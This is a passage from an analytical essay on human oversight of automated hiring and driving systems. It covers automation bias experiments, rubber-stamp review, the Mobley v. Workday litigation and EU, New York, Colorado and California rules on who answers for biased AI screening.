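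This one-sided feedback makes screening software look better than it is. In the example, the software missed half of the good applicants, but most of the people on its list were suitable, so the employer will probably be happy with whomever it hires, and the recruiter gets no sign that anything went wrong. When a car fails without warning, the result is often a near miss or a crash that somebody notices, but a wrongful rejection may never be noticed.

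The scoring program that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe has the same blind spot, because it learned only from current employees and not from the people the company turned away. If earlier recruiters rejected most applicants with career breaks, for instance, the training data would contain little evidence of how well such people do the job. Retraining the program on the people it later selects would not supply the missing evidence.

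### Following a biased recommendation

Even when recruiters can see every applicant, they may not correct the software's mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would follow racially biased recommendations when choosing applicants to interview.

The analysis covered 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three applicants. Two applicants were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and all four had work histories of similar quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the simulated software never recommended him. Participants who avoided him had to choose two applicants from one racial group and one from the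 other.

Participants made their first decision without recommendations. They then saw even-handed, moderately biased and extremely biased recommendations in random order. To create the moderately biased ones, the researchers measured how three real language models ranked résumés, then either copied or reversed the bias in those rankings. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as computer systems analyst.

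| Recommendations | How often the software favoured white applicants | How likely participants were to choose more white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white applicants | 0% | 9% |

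Participants showed no significant racial preference when they chose without the software, but they copied its bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted only a little when it was extreme. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were not fully protected, and were still about 45% less likely to favour white applicants for these jobs when it recommended only non-white ones.

The four qualified applicants in the experiment were about equally good, so participants could use the software's recommendation as a tiebreaker without choosing a worse applicant. The experiment therefore does not show that people would accept a clearly worse applicant because software recommended one. Each participant also saw each kind of bias only once, and one list with two white men recommended is not much evidence of prejudice. A recruiter who uses the same program for months has a better chance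 of noticing a pattern.

The participants were not professional recruiters either, although hiring experience made no clear difference to the results. Time pressure or inattention also seems to have affected them, because the researchers discarded 15% of the decisions for including the unqualified applicant. But they had one advantage over the recruiter with 50 files, because they could see the applicants the software had not recommended.

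Real language models can have strong biases. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an earlier audit by two of the same researchers, Wilson and Caliskan, in which models preferred résumés with white-associated names to those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. The paper also warns that language models do not always simply reproduce historical patterns of bias, so a recruiter who looks only for familiar kinds of discrimination may miss others.

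### Better software and less effort

Accurate software gives recruiters less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this problem mathematically. Suppose a recruiter gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses 0.2 points for the effort of checking a file. Checking is then worthwhile only if the software has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, so a recruiter will check software that is right 75% of the time but not software that is right 85% of the time. The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, so the recruiter with the less accurate software makes no mistakes, while the other is wrong 15% of the time.

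Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software engineering job. He told them to judge only mathematical ability and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew which decisions were correct. Only the last 32 applications counted, after the recruiters had reviewed four unaided and eight for practice with their assigned software, if any.

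He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without software or with one of three programs, and told those with a program how accurate it was. The table combines the unaided group's results with his estimates of how much each program changed those results.

| Software | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 72% | 20 seconds |
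| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% program spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% program. But they were not significantly faster than recruiters with no software, so the clearest effect is that the weaker program made people work harder. The extra effort achieved little, since the two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker program did better on a ten-point score that also counted how confident they were, but the difference was only borderline significant.

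Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes instead that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The better program would have made 85% of the decisions correctly by itself, but recruiters who used it managed only 74%, so they must have overturned many more good recommendations than bad ones. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the programs' descriptions differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy. One was said to have performed "very well", for example, and the other only "well".

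Collins's criticism exposes a weakness in the model. If recruiters working alone are wrong 28% of the time, checking does not reliably reveal the right answer. Paying attention is therefore only part of ability. A recruiter who usually defers to a more accurate program may be acting sensibly, like the dairy operator who trusted a very reliable alert.

However, recruiters in the experiment selected only for mathematical ability, and the correct choices were known. An ordinary employer doesn't know the correct choices, and its software may be predicting the wrong thing, such as whom past managers liked. A recruiter who knows the job might notice that. The practice rounds also told recruiters when they had rejected someone they should have interviewed, which recruiters rarely learn in real hiring.

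### Telling a decision from a rubber stamp

Many employers keep a person in the process. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the company Resume Builder in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. That figure does not measure how thorough the review was. Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person does little more than approve the machine's output, and he proposes seven criteria for recognising them. The table applies these criteria to the recruiter with 50 files and unexplained scores.

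| Wagner's criterion | Sign of a rubber stamp | The recruiter's position |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | Three minutes for each listed applicant and none for the others |
| Qualification | The person lacks the skills for the task | Knows the job but perhaps not how the software goes wrong |
| Liability | The person bears heavy legal liability if the system fails | Depends on the law and the employer |
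| Support | The person gets little help with demanding work | May have nobody to ask about a strange score |
| Adaptation | The person must adapt to the system | Works through the list in the order the software sets |
| Information | The person cannot see everything relevant | Sees no reasons for the scores and no rejected files |
| Agency | The person cannot change decisions or seldom does | May reject a listed applicant but cannot easily restore a missing one |

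Wagner uses the liability criterion because, when someone with little influence carries a great deal of liability, the organisation may be keeping them there mainly to take the blame. Elish's moral crumple zone describes much the same position. The criterion is consistent with the principle that people with more control should usually carry more responsibility.

By these criteria, the recruiter makes a partly informed decision about the 50 listed applicants and no real decision about the other 950. An employer should therefore apply the criteria to each group separately. Otherwise, thorough work on the shortlist could make it look as if a person controlled the whole process.

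The agency criterion needs to change. Wagner expects a reviewer with real agency to overrule the machine regularly, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters made their results worse by overruling good software. The entropy measure has a similar flaw, since unpredictable decisions raise the score whether or not they are good. A better criterion would be whether recruiters overrule the software when they have a good reason. An employer could test this by adding a few files with known scoring errors to the list and counting how many the recruiters catch.

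Tech Policy Press points out that a system may log an approval as a human decision without recording whether the reviewer had any other practical choice. It calls the reviewer's position "agency without authority". Many recruiters instead have the authority to object to the software's ranking under company rules, but lack the information to know when they should.

### Ways to raise a recruiter's ability

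Employers can give recruiters the reasons behind each score. A reason is useful only if it relates to the job. A low score for "creativity" means little until the recruiter knows what the program counts as creative. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore recommend that applicants, employers and software use the same job-specific definition of competence. Wilson and colleagues report that some studies of explanations in general found that they reduce people's overreliance on AI, while others found that the benefit depends on the kind of explanation. One study found explanations more valuable when the task was difficult, which is encouraging for hiring.

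Recruiters can also read a sample of the rejected files. In the example, 50 files picked at random from the 950 rejections would take another two and a half hours to read and contain one or two good applicants on average, with about a 19% chance of containing none. If recruiters judged 72% of the files correctly, as Dell'Acqua's unaided recruiters did, they would find about one good applicant in the sample and wrongly approve about 14 unsuitable ones.

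Sampling rejected files is a poor way to find individual applicants who were wrongly turned down, but it could reveal a fault that affects many files, such as low scores for everyone whose recording had poor sound. Reading the files just below the pass mark would probably turn up more good applicants, but it would miss any group that the software scores far too low.

Sampling still cannot show how rejected applicants would have performed. To learn that, an employer would have to move some of them forward despite their scores and track how the ones it hires perform. Dell'Acqua cites research by Bo Cowgill suggesting that inconsistent human decisions can help in a similar way, because they let through people a strict rule would exclude, giving the algorithm more varied data to learn from. Some of the people hired this way may do badly, though.

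Recruiters could also record their own judgement before they see the score. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly when they had no recommendations, which suggests that a first judgement could be free of the software's bias. But the experiment did not test whether people would stick to their first judgement after seeing a recommendation for the same applicants. Judging first could also lower accuracy if it made recruiters more attached to their own mistakes, and it would not help applicants missing from the list.

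There is little evidence that giving recruiters more time per file improves their decisions. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the weaker program took 50% more time than the unaided group and made only slightly more correct decisions. He did not assign the extra time, and they also had a program to consult, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so their study does not test that effect either.

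Training might help recruiters resist bias. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and social status were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit stereotypes. However, none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

Audits are better suited to finding bias because they compare hundreds of decisions at once. However, a Stanford study reported by Fortune (2026) found that pooling results across positions and employers can hide disparities. The invented figures below show how.

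| Job | Group A: passed / applied | Group B: passed / applied |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 120 / 200 (60%) | 160 / 400 (40%) |
| Analyst | 60 / 400 (15%) | 20 / 200 (10%) |
| Both jobs together | 180 / 600 (30%) | 180 / 600 (30%) |

Group B does worse in both jobs, but the combined rates are equal because more of its members applied for the job that is easier to get. The Stanford researchers recommend measuring each position separately, which an employer can do, and watching for patterns across employers, which requires the vendor, a regulator or independent researchers. No individual recruiter has the data to do either.

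### Who gets the blame for a biased rejection

People tend to be less angry about discrimination when an algorithm causes it, according to most of the eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022). In one study, 770 people read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that an algorithm had given women low ratings at the first stage, and the others read that a human specialist had. In both versions, a hiring committee saw only the applicants who had passed that stage.

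On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' outrage averaged 61 when an algorithm was at fault and 73 when a human was. They considered the algorithm less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. In another study, telling people that the programmers worked for a company known for sexism raised outrage at the algorithm to the level for a human.

The employer does not necessarily benefit from this leniency. When Bigman and colleagues asked participants about outrage at the company, they were angrier at the company that used an algorithm even before they heard of any discrimination (24 against 11). Learning about the discrimination raised their anger at that company by less, and the final ratings (65 and 60) did not differ significantly.

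The researchers also asked 225 men whether the company should be legally liable, and the average rating was 49 for discrimination by an algorithm and 67 for discrimination by a human. But the question was about intentional discrimination, and participants had read that this kind of claim requires intent. Their lower rating for the algorithm may therefore be reasonable, and it does not show that they would excuse the company under a law that does not require intent.

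*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a later paper, reports the opposite result. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people considered an algorithm more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. One researcher worked on both projects, so the conflict is unlikely to come simply from rival groups with different expectations. It remains unclear when people see an algorithm as prejudiced and when as neutral.

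These studies compare an algorithm with a human who does the same job. None includes a recruiter who approves an algorithm's list, so they cannot show whether that recruiter would take the blame, as the driver Robyn did in Beckers and colleagues' experiment. A study could test this by asking participants to rate the blame of the recruiter, the employer and the vendor separately, and by telling only half of them that the recruiter never saw the rejected files.

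## How law divides responsibility for an automated rejection

An applicant who suspects unfair screening might blame the recruiter, the employer or the vendor that sold the software. American law largely protects the recruiter from liability. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of the main federal laws against job discrimination. The court reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers because of their limited resources, so it could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable. It also thought that an employer that has to pay will soon correct its staff. It is harder to divide responsibility between the employer, which decides whom to hire, and the vendor, which decides how the software ranks people.

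### Why Derek Mobley sued the vendor

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 without success. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., so it seems unlikely that a person read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

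Mobley's main claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. He has to identify the practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it. Proving this would require statistics on many applicants, because his own rejections cannot prove it. Even without bias, if every application had a 2% chance of leading to an interview, about 13% of people who applied 100 times would never get one.

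The federal statutes cover employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in July 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional part of its job to it, such as rejecting applicants. By Mobley's account, Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

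Judge Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work. Otherwise, employers could hand hiring to programs and leave applicants with little recourse.

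At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday about an imaginary vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, while the employers using it do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination without knowing about the screening. If the vendor were not liable either, it appeared to Judge Lin that nobody would be. This responsibility gap would be artificial, since the vendor is plainly to blame and would escape liability only because of the law's categories.

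Mobley lost on two other points. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported his theory that Workday was an employment agency, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Judge Lin rejected it because an employment agency "procures" employees, meaning it finds candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because, even if Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, knowledge alone does not amount to intent.

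All of this came before any trial. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

### How many people the case covers

In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is lenient and that certification only means notifying people who might join. The collective covers people who have applied since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

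Workday replied that the collective had no members because the company recommends nobody. But one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin thought that a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend, even if the software cannot reject anyone by itself. The question of whether the ratings disadvantage older people is common to all members, however much weight each employer gives the ratings.

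Chang writes that the collective covers about 1.1 billion "processed" applications, but according to the order, Workday stated that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period. The figure counts applications, not people, and does not show how many the AI features had scored. Judge Lin called it a rough estimate that did not account for the limits of the collective. A little over 15,000 people had joined by November 2026.

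### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have accepted that reading. Judge Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026), but dismissed the California claims and one woman's disability claim until the plaintiffs supplied more detail. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, concluded that the ruling changed little.

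The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and on 22 June Judge Lin let the California claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, which was enough to connect the claims to the state. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Judge Lin answered that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so a vendor can be liable even if the employer using its tools is not.

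She did remove one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans and a new theory based on how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim, finding that it would not end the case any sooner (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, with claims based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have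 to examine, for each job, whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. For most of the 15,000 applicants, it says, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

That last point could seriously damage the plaintiffs' case, since a disparate impact claim depends on both the disparity and its cause. Workday makes a weaker argument when it points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail at any employer. If 98% failed without the feature and 99% with it, the feature would have halved applicants' chances, yet a few people's experiences of the two groups would still look alike. Judge Lin will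 hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### An agent the employer cannot watch

The less control employers have over screening software, the stronger the reason to hold its vendor responsible, but the harder it is to call a vendor such as Workday their agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American case law, defines an agent as someone who acts on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. An employer that buys screening software usually cannot inspect its decision rules or supervise it as it works. Judge Lin relied on this lack of control, reasoning that holding Workday liable would not simply duplicate the employers' liability because Mobley had not alleged that the tools were under their "tight control".

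If the customer can neither direct nor monitor the software's decisions, the vendor can argue in its defence that it resembles an independent contractor, who sells a result and decides how to produce it. On this argument, the statutes' words "any agent" would not cover the vendor.

Chang answers that agency law requires only a right of control, which the employer need not use. According to the *Restatement*, a person can be an agent even though the employer has no right to control how that person exercises professional judgement. A company cannot tell its lawyer how to reason, but it can give instructions and end the relationship. Chang argues that Workday's customers keep similar rights. They can cancel the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results and override individual decisions. They have handed over the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this arrangement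 "Functional Control Inversion" and finds it implicit in the 2024 ruling, although Judge Lin does not use the term. A contract that labelled the vendor an independent contractor would not settle the matter either, because courts look at the actual relationship.

This is a plausible reading of agency law, but not every right on Chang's list helps distinguish an agent from an ordinary vendor. Any customer can cancel a software subscription, even one for a spreadsheet, so a right to cancel cannot make a vendor an agent. Workday is different because the employer delegated a decision to it. The right of control mainly confirms that the employer could take that decision back.

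Having the right to audit the software and override its scores also doesn't mean that an employer has the information to do either well. Courts applying agency law can overlook this when the purpose is to bring the vendor within a statute. It would be unfair to apply the same reasoning to a recruiter who could not tell which scores to override.

A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the tools make no hiring decisions. This public position is hard to reconcile with Workday's independent-contractor argument. If customers have full control, the control that agency law requires is present, and Workday has to argue instead that customers delegated nothing to it.

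Chang proposes that a vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if they treat them as one factor among several. A recruiter's formal final say would therefore not protect the vendor. Chang cites *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that a manager's own judgement does not necessarily break the link between a biased subordinate's act and a dismissal. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people copied moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, which suggests that biased recommendations often have a strong influence on hiring decisions too.

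Chang's test has no numerical threshold and can produce strange results. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters whose software was right 85% of the time followed it on 74% of applications. The software was therefore more than a minor factor, but the recruiters did more than approve its recommendations. A vendor could also be an agent for one customer but not for another that bought the same program. Judge Lin's 2025 approach avoids some of these difficulties because she treated a biased rating as a common problem regardless of how much weight each employer gave it. In 2027 she will decide, among other things, whether that approach holds up after a closer look at the evidence.

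Even a vendor that strongly influences the ranking may be unable to check its effects. Workday hosts the applicants' data, but its contracts bar it from looking at confidential personal data unless a court orders it to. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that when the plaintiffs sought data from third parties, some told them to ask Workday. Judge Lin urged the parties to work it out together. If each side can refer requests for the records to the other, nobody can measure the bias, and the parties never get to argue over who controlled it.

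The American approach can thus reach the party with the most control over the ranking, and the presence of a nominal reviewer should not prevent this. But it works slowly and at the applicants' expense. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the court has not yet considered whether the software is biased. The federal government also offers less help than it did. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and that April the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue, because their claims are based on statutes.

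In January 2026, some applicants tried another route and sued Eightfold, whose software also ranks candidates, under laws on consumer reports. They say it compiled reports on them from unverified outside sources without their knowledge or consent. Chang thinks they chose these laws because Eightfold plays a smaller role, recommending people for a recruiter to review rather than rejecting them itself. Such a claim does not require proof of bias or agency. If it succeeds, applicants would gain some ability to see and correct the information the software holds about them.

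### Competence, training and authority in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties in advance. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk" and divides the duties between the vendor (the "provider") and the employer (the "deployer").

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

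This comes close to a statutory version of the proportionality principle. The Act lists competence, training and support, which are parts of ability, alongside authority. It also assigns each duty to the party that can carry it out. An employer cannot explain a score if the vendor's program provides no explanation, and decisions about training recruiters belong to the employer rather than the vendor. Either party can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

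Having a human reviewer in name only does not exempt a scoring program from the Act. The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision, unless they profile people, and scoring applicants on their traits or likely performance is profiling. An employer with such a reviewer would also breach Article 26.

The main weakness of both articles is that they do not mention time for review, although "necessary support" might cover it. A trained recruiter with full authority and three minutes for each file could meet the requirements as written and still miss most errors. Regulators have a stronger case with the 950 applicants whom the recruiter never sees. A recruiter can hardly reverse an output that the screen does not display, so Article 14 arguably requires vendors to make rejected files accessible.

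Employers have not had to prove any of this yet. The duties for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 instead.

### When a score is already a decision

An older European rule applies now. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention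 and contest the result.

Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an employer might be able to avoid it by having someone click "approve". European data protection regulators narrowed this loophole in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

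The EU's Court of Justice closed more of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions, a defence very similar to Workday's. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

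The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, while the agency that had the explanation would not have to give it. Seven months later, Judge Lin reasoned similarly about a vendor that knows what its tool does and an employer that does not. Both courts looked past the last human in the chain to whoever had in effect settled the result.

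SCHUFA's legal position differs from that of many hiring vendors. The duties in Article 22 fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business and was a controller. A hiring vendor that scores applicants on an employer's instructions is often only a "processor", so the employer is responsible for the automated decision. The vendor has more influence over the ranking, but it is not a controller unless it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its models.

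The court also left "draws strongly" undefined. In the scored interview, Article 22 seems clearly to apply to anyone below the pass mark, because the score alone led to the rejection. It is less clear whether it applies to the people on the shortlist. An employer whose recruiters read every file and often depart from the score would have a good argument that it does not.

### New York City's bias audits

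New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion, so whether it applies depends on how much discretion humans keep. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool passes 7% of men and 3% of women, the women's impact ratio is 3 / 7, or 0.43. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool, although the figure could help a plaintiff in a discrimination lawsuit. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested Mobley's age claim.

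The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The definition is met only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 35%, the recruiter's impression 40% and a written test 25%. The law imposes no duties on that employer, even though the score may determine the outcome in many close cases. If the score counted for 40% and the impression for 35%, the whole law would apply. Employers also judge for themselves whether they meet the definition, and those that admit they do take on the law's duties.

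Compliance appears to be low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Neither they nor the public could tell whether the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that had decided its tool was outside the law's definition would also publish nothing.

New York City's Local Law 144 places its main duties on the employer, not the vendor that built the ranking, and an employer can avoid the law by giving a human reviewer slightly more weight than the software. Enforcement has done little to change this. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day. But in December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, criticised the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed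 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies.

### Colorado, Connecticut and California

State laws are moving away from New York City's test, though not always towards stricter duties. Colorado passed the most ambitious one in 2024. It would have required employers to take "reasonable care" against discrimination by high-risk systems, and in March 2026 HR Dive still expected it to take effect at the end of June. In May, legislators replaced it with a narrower statute that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law covers tools that materially influence a decision, even if a person signs off on the result. It focuses on notice, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, and a chance to correct data and request human review, though that review helps only the applicants who ask for it.

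Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from citing AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. This rule does not by itself make the AI's maker liable.

California has two sets of rules, which deal with human reviewers in different ways.

| California rules | In force | Who has the duties | What a human reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights regulations | Since October 2025 | Employers and their agents, which can include vendors | Nothing, because the rules also cover software that only assists a human decision |
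| Privacy regulations on automated decisions | Employers must comply from 1 January 2027 | Businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law | The rules do not apply if the reviewer meets three conditions |

California's civil rights regulations define an agent as anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system. Chang notes that this definition closely follows Judge Lin's reasoning and treats it as support for the agency theory. The definition is good evidence of California law but weaker evidence of what Congress meant by "agent" decades earlier. The argument about control matters much less for applicants who can sue under California law, because the definition depends on the function and does not mention control.

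The privacy regulations come closest to the proportionality principle of any American rule considered here. They count a person as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The recruiter with 50 files might meet all three conditions for the shortlist if the employer explained the scores. The employer could not claim human involvement for the other 950 applicants, whose files nobody opened. Like Article 26, however, the definition sets no minimum time per file.

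## Who answers when the operator had little control

A driver who had one second to react, or a recruiter who never saw the rejected files, may deserve no blame for the result. Other people shaped that result earlier, usually with more time and better information. The first table lists these people for the supervised car. Its row for the deploying organisation covers companies that run a fleet or test their own cars, as Uber did in Tempe, and doesn't apply to privately owned cars.

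| Party | What they decided | What they could foresee | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | What the car recognises, when the alarm sounds, whether to monitor the driver | The software will miss some objects, and drivers' attention will fade | The software, the alarm and the monitoring |
| Seller | What the advertising and the manual promise | Buyers will trust a car advertised as driving itself | The advertising and the instructions |
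| Deploying organisation | Who supervises, on which roads and for how long | Supervisors lose vigilance on long shifts | Shifts, routes and the number of people in the car |
| Regulator | Which cars may use public roads | Patterns across many crash reports | The conditions of approval, up to a ban |
| Driver | When to switch the automation on, whether to keep watching | Reading will slow their response | Their own attention, and the car's path if there is time |

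The second table does the same for the scored interview.

| Party | What they decided | What they could foresee | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Which traits to score and how to train the program | Old evaluations may contain favouritism | The data, the tests for bias and the explanations |
| Seller | What to tell employers about accuracy and fairness | Employers will rely on claims they cannot check | The claims and the terms of sale |
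| Employer | Whether to buy, where to set the pass mark, how many files each recruiter reads | Nobody will notice good applicants among the rejections unless someone looks | The pass mark, the workload and whether to use the program at all |
| Regulator | Which programs need audits | Disparities across many employers | Audit rules and penalties |
| Recruiter | Whom to choose from the list | Some scores will be wrong | Decisions about the listed applicants |

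Operators deal with errors one at a time, while the other parties can change how often errors happen.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, take this wider view of the Tempe crash. They provisionally assign some moral blame to Uber as well as the safety driver, because Uber chose to test features on public roads that were not yet safe. They also assign some to Arizona's authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities also owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

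### Many hands

When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it existed in bureaucracies and large companies long before AI.

A driver can be left with too little time to take over even when no team has made an obvious mistake. Suppose a car's sensors pick up a stopped lorry six seconds before impact. The recognition software needs two seconds to classify it. The braking team has added a one-second delay to prevent false alarms, and the interface team shows a visual message for one second before the loud sound. That leaves the driver two seconds, less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Each team can defend its own delay, but nobody had the job of adding them up. With so many people involved, that omission is hard to see, but a manager who should have assigned the job may be to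 blame for it.

Other cases have no such omission. Even if the developers tested the scoring program on a wide range of people and the employer supplied honest evaluations, the program may still treat one group unfairly because of a pattern that neither could have found alone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that "many things" are often involved as well as many hands, since sensors, processors and several AI programs affect one another.

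### Recording decisions and their effects

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' remedy is the fourth property of a system under meaningful human control, an explicit link between what the system does and the decisions of people who are aware of their responsibility. The forward link requires people who make a morally important decision to know at the time that they are responsible for it. The backward link requires that anyone who starts from a harmful result can readily identify the human decisions that led to it. They acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did, but they think it necessary because without a record nobody could check that people had decided responsibly, even if everyone had.

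They therefore want developers and users to log all relevant decisions about design, use and policy. They do not specify what the logs should contain in their two scenarios, but the table suggests useful entries.

| Entry | Supervised car | Scored interview |
|---|---|---|
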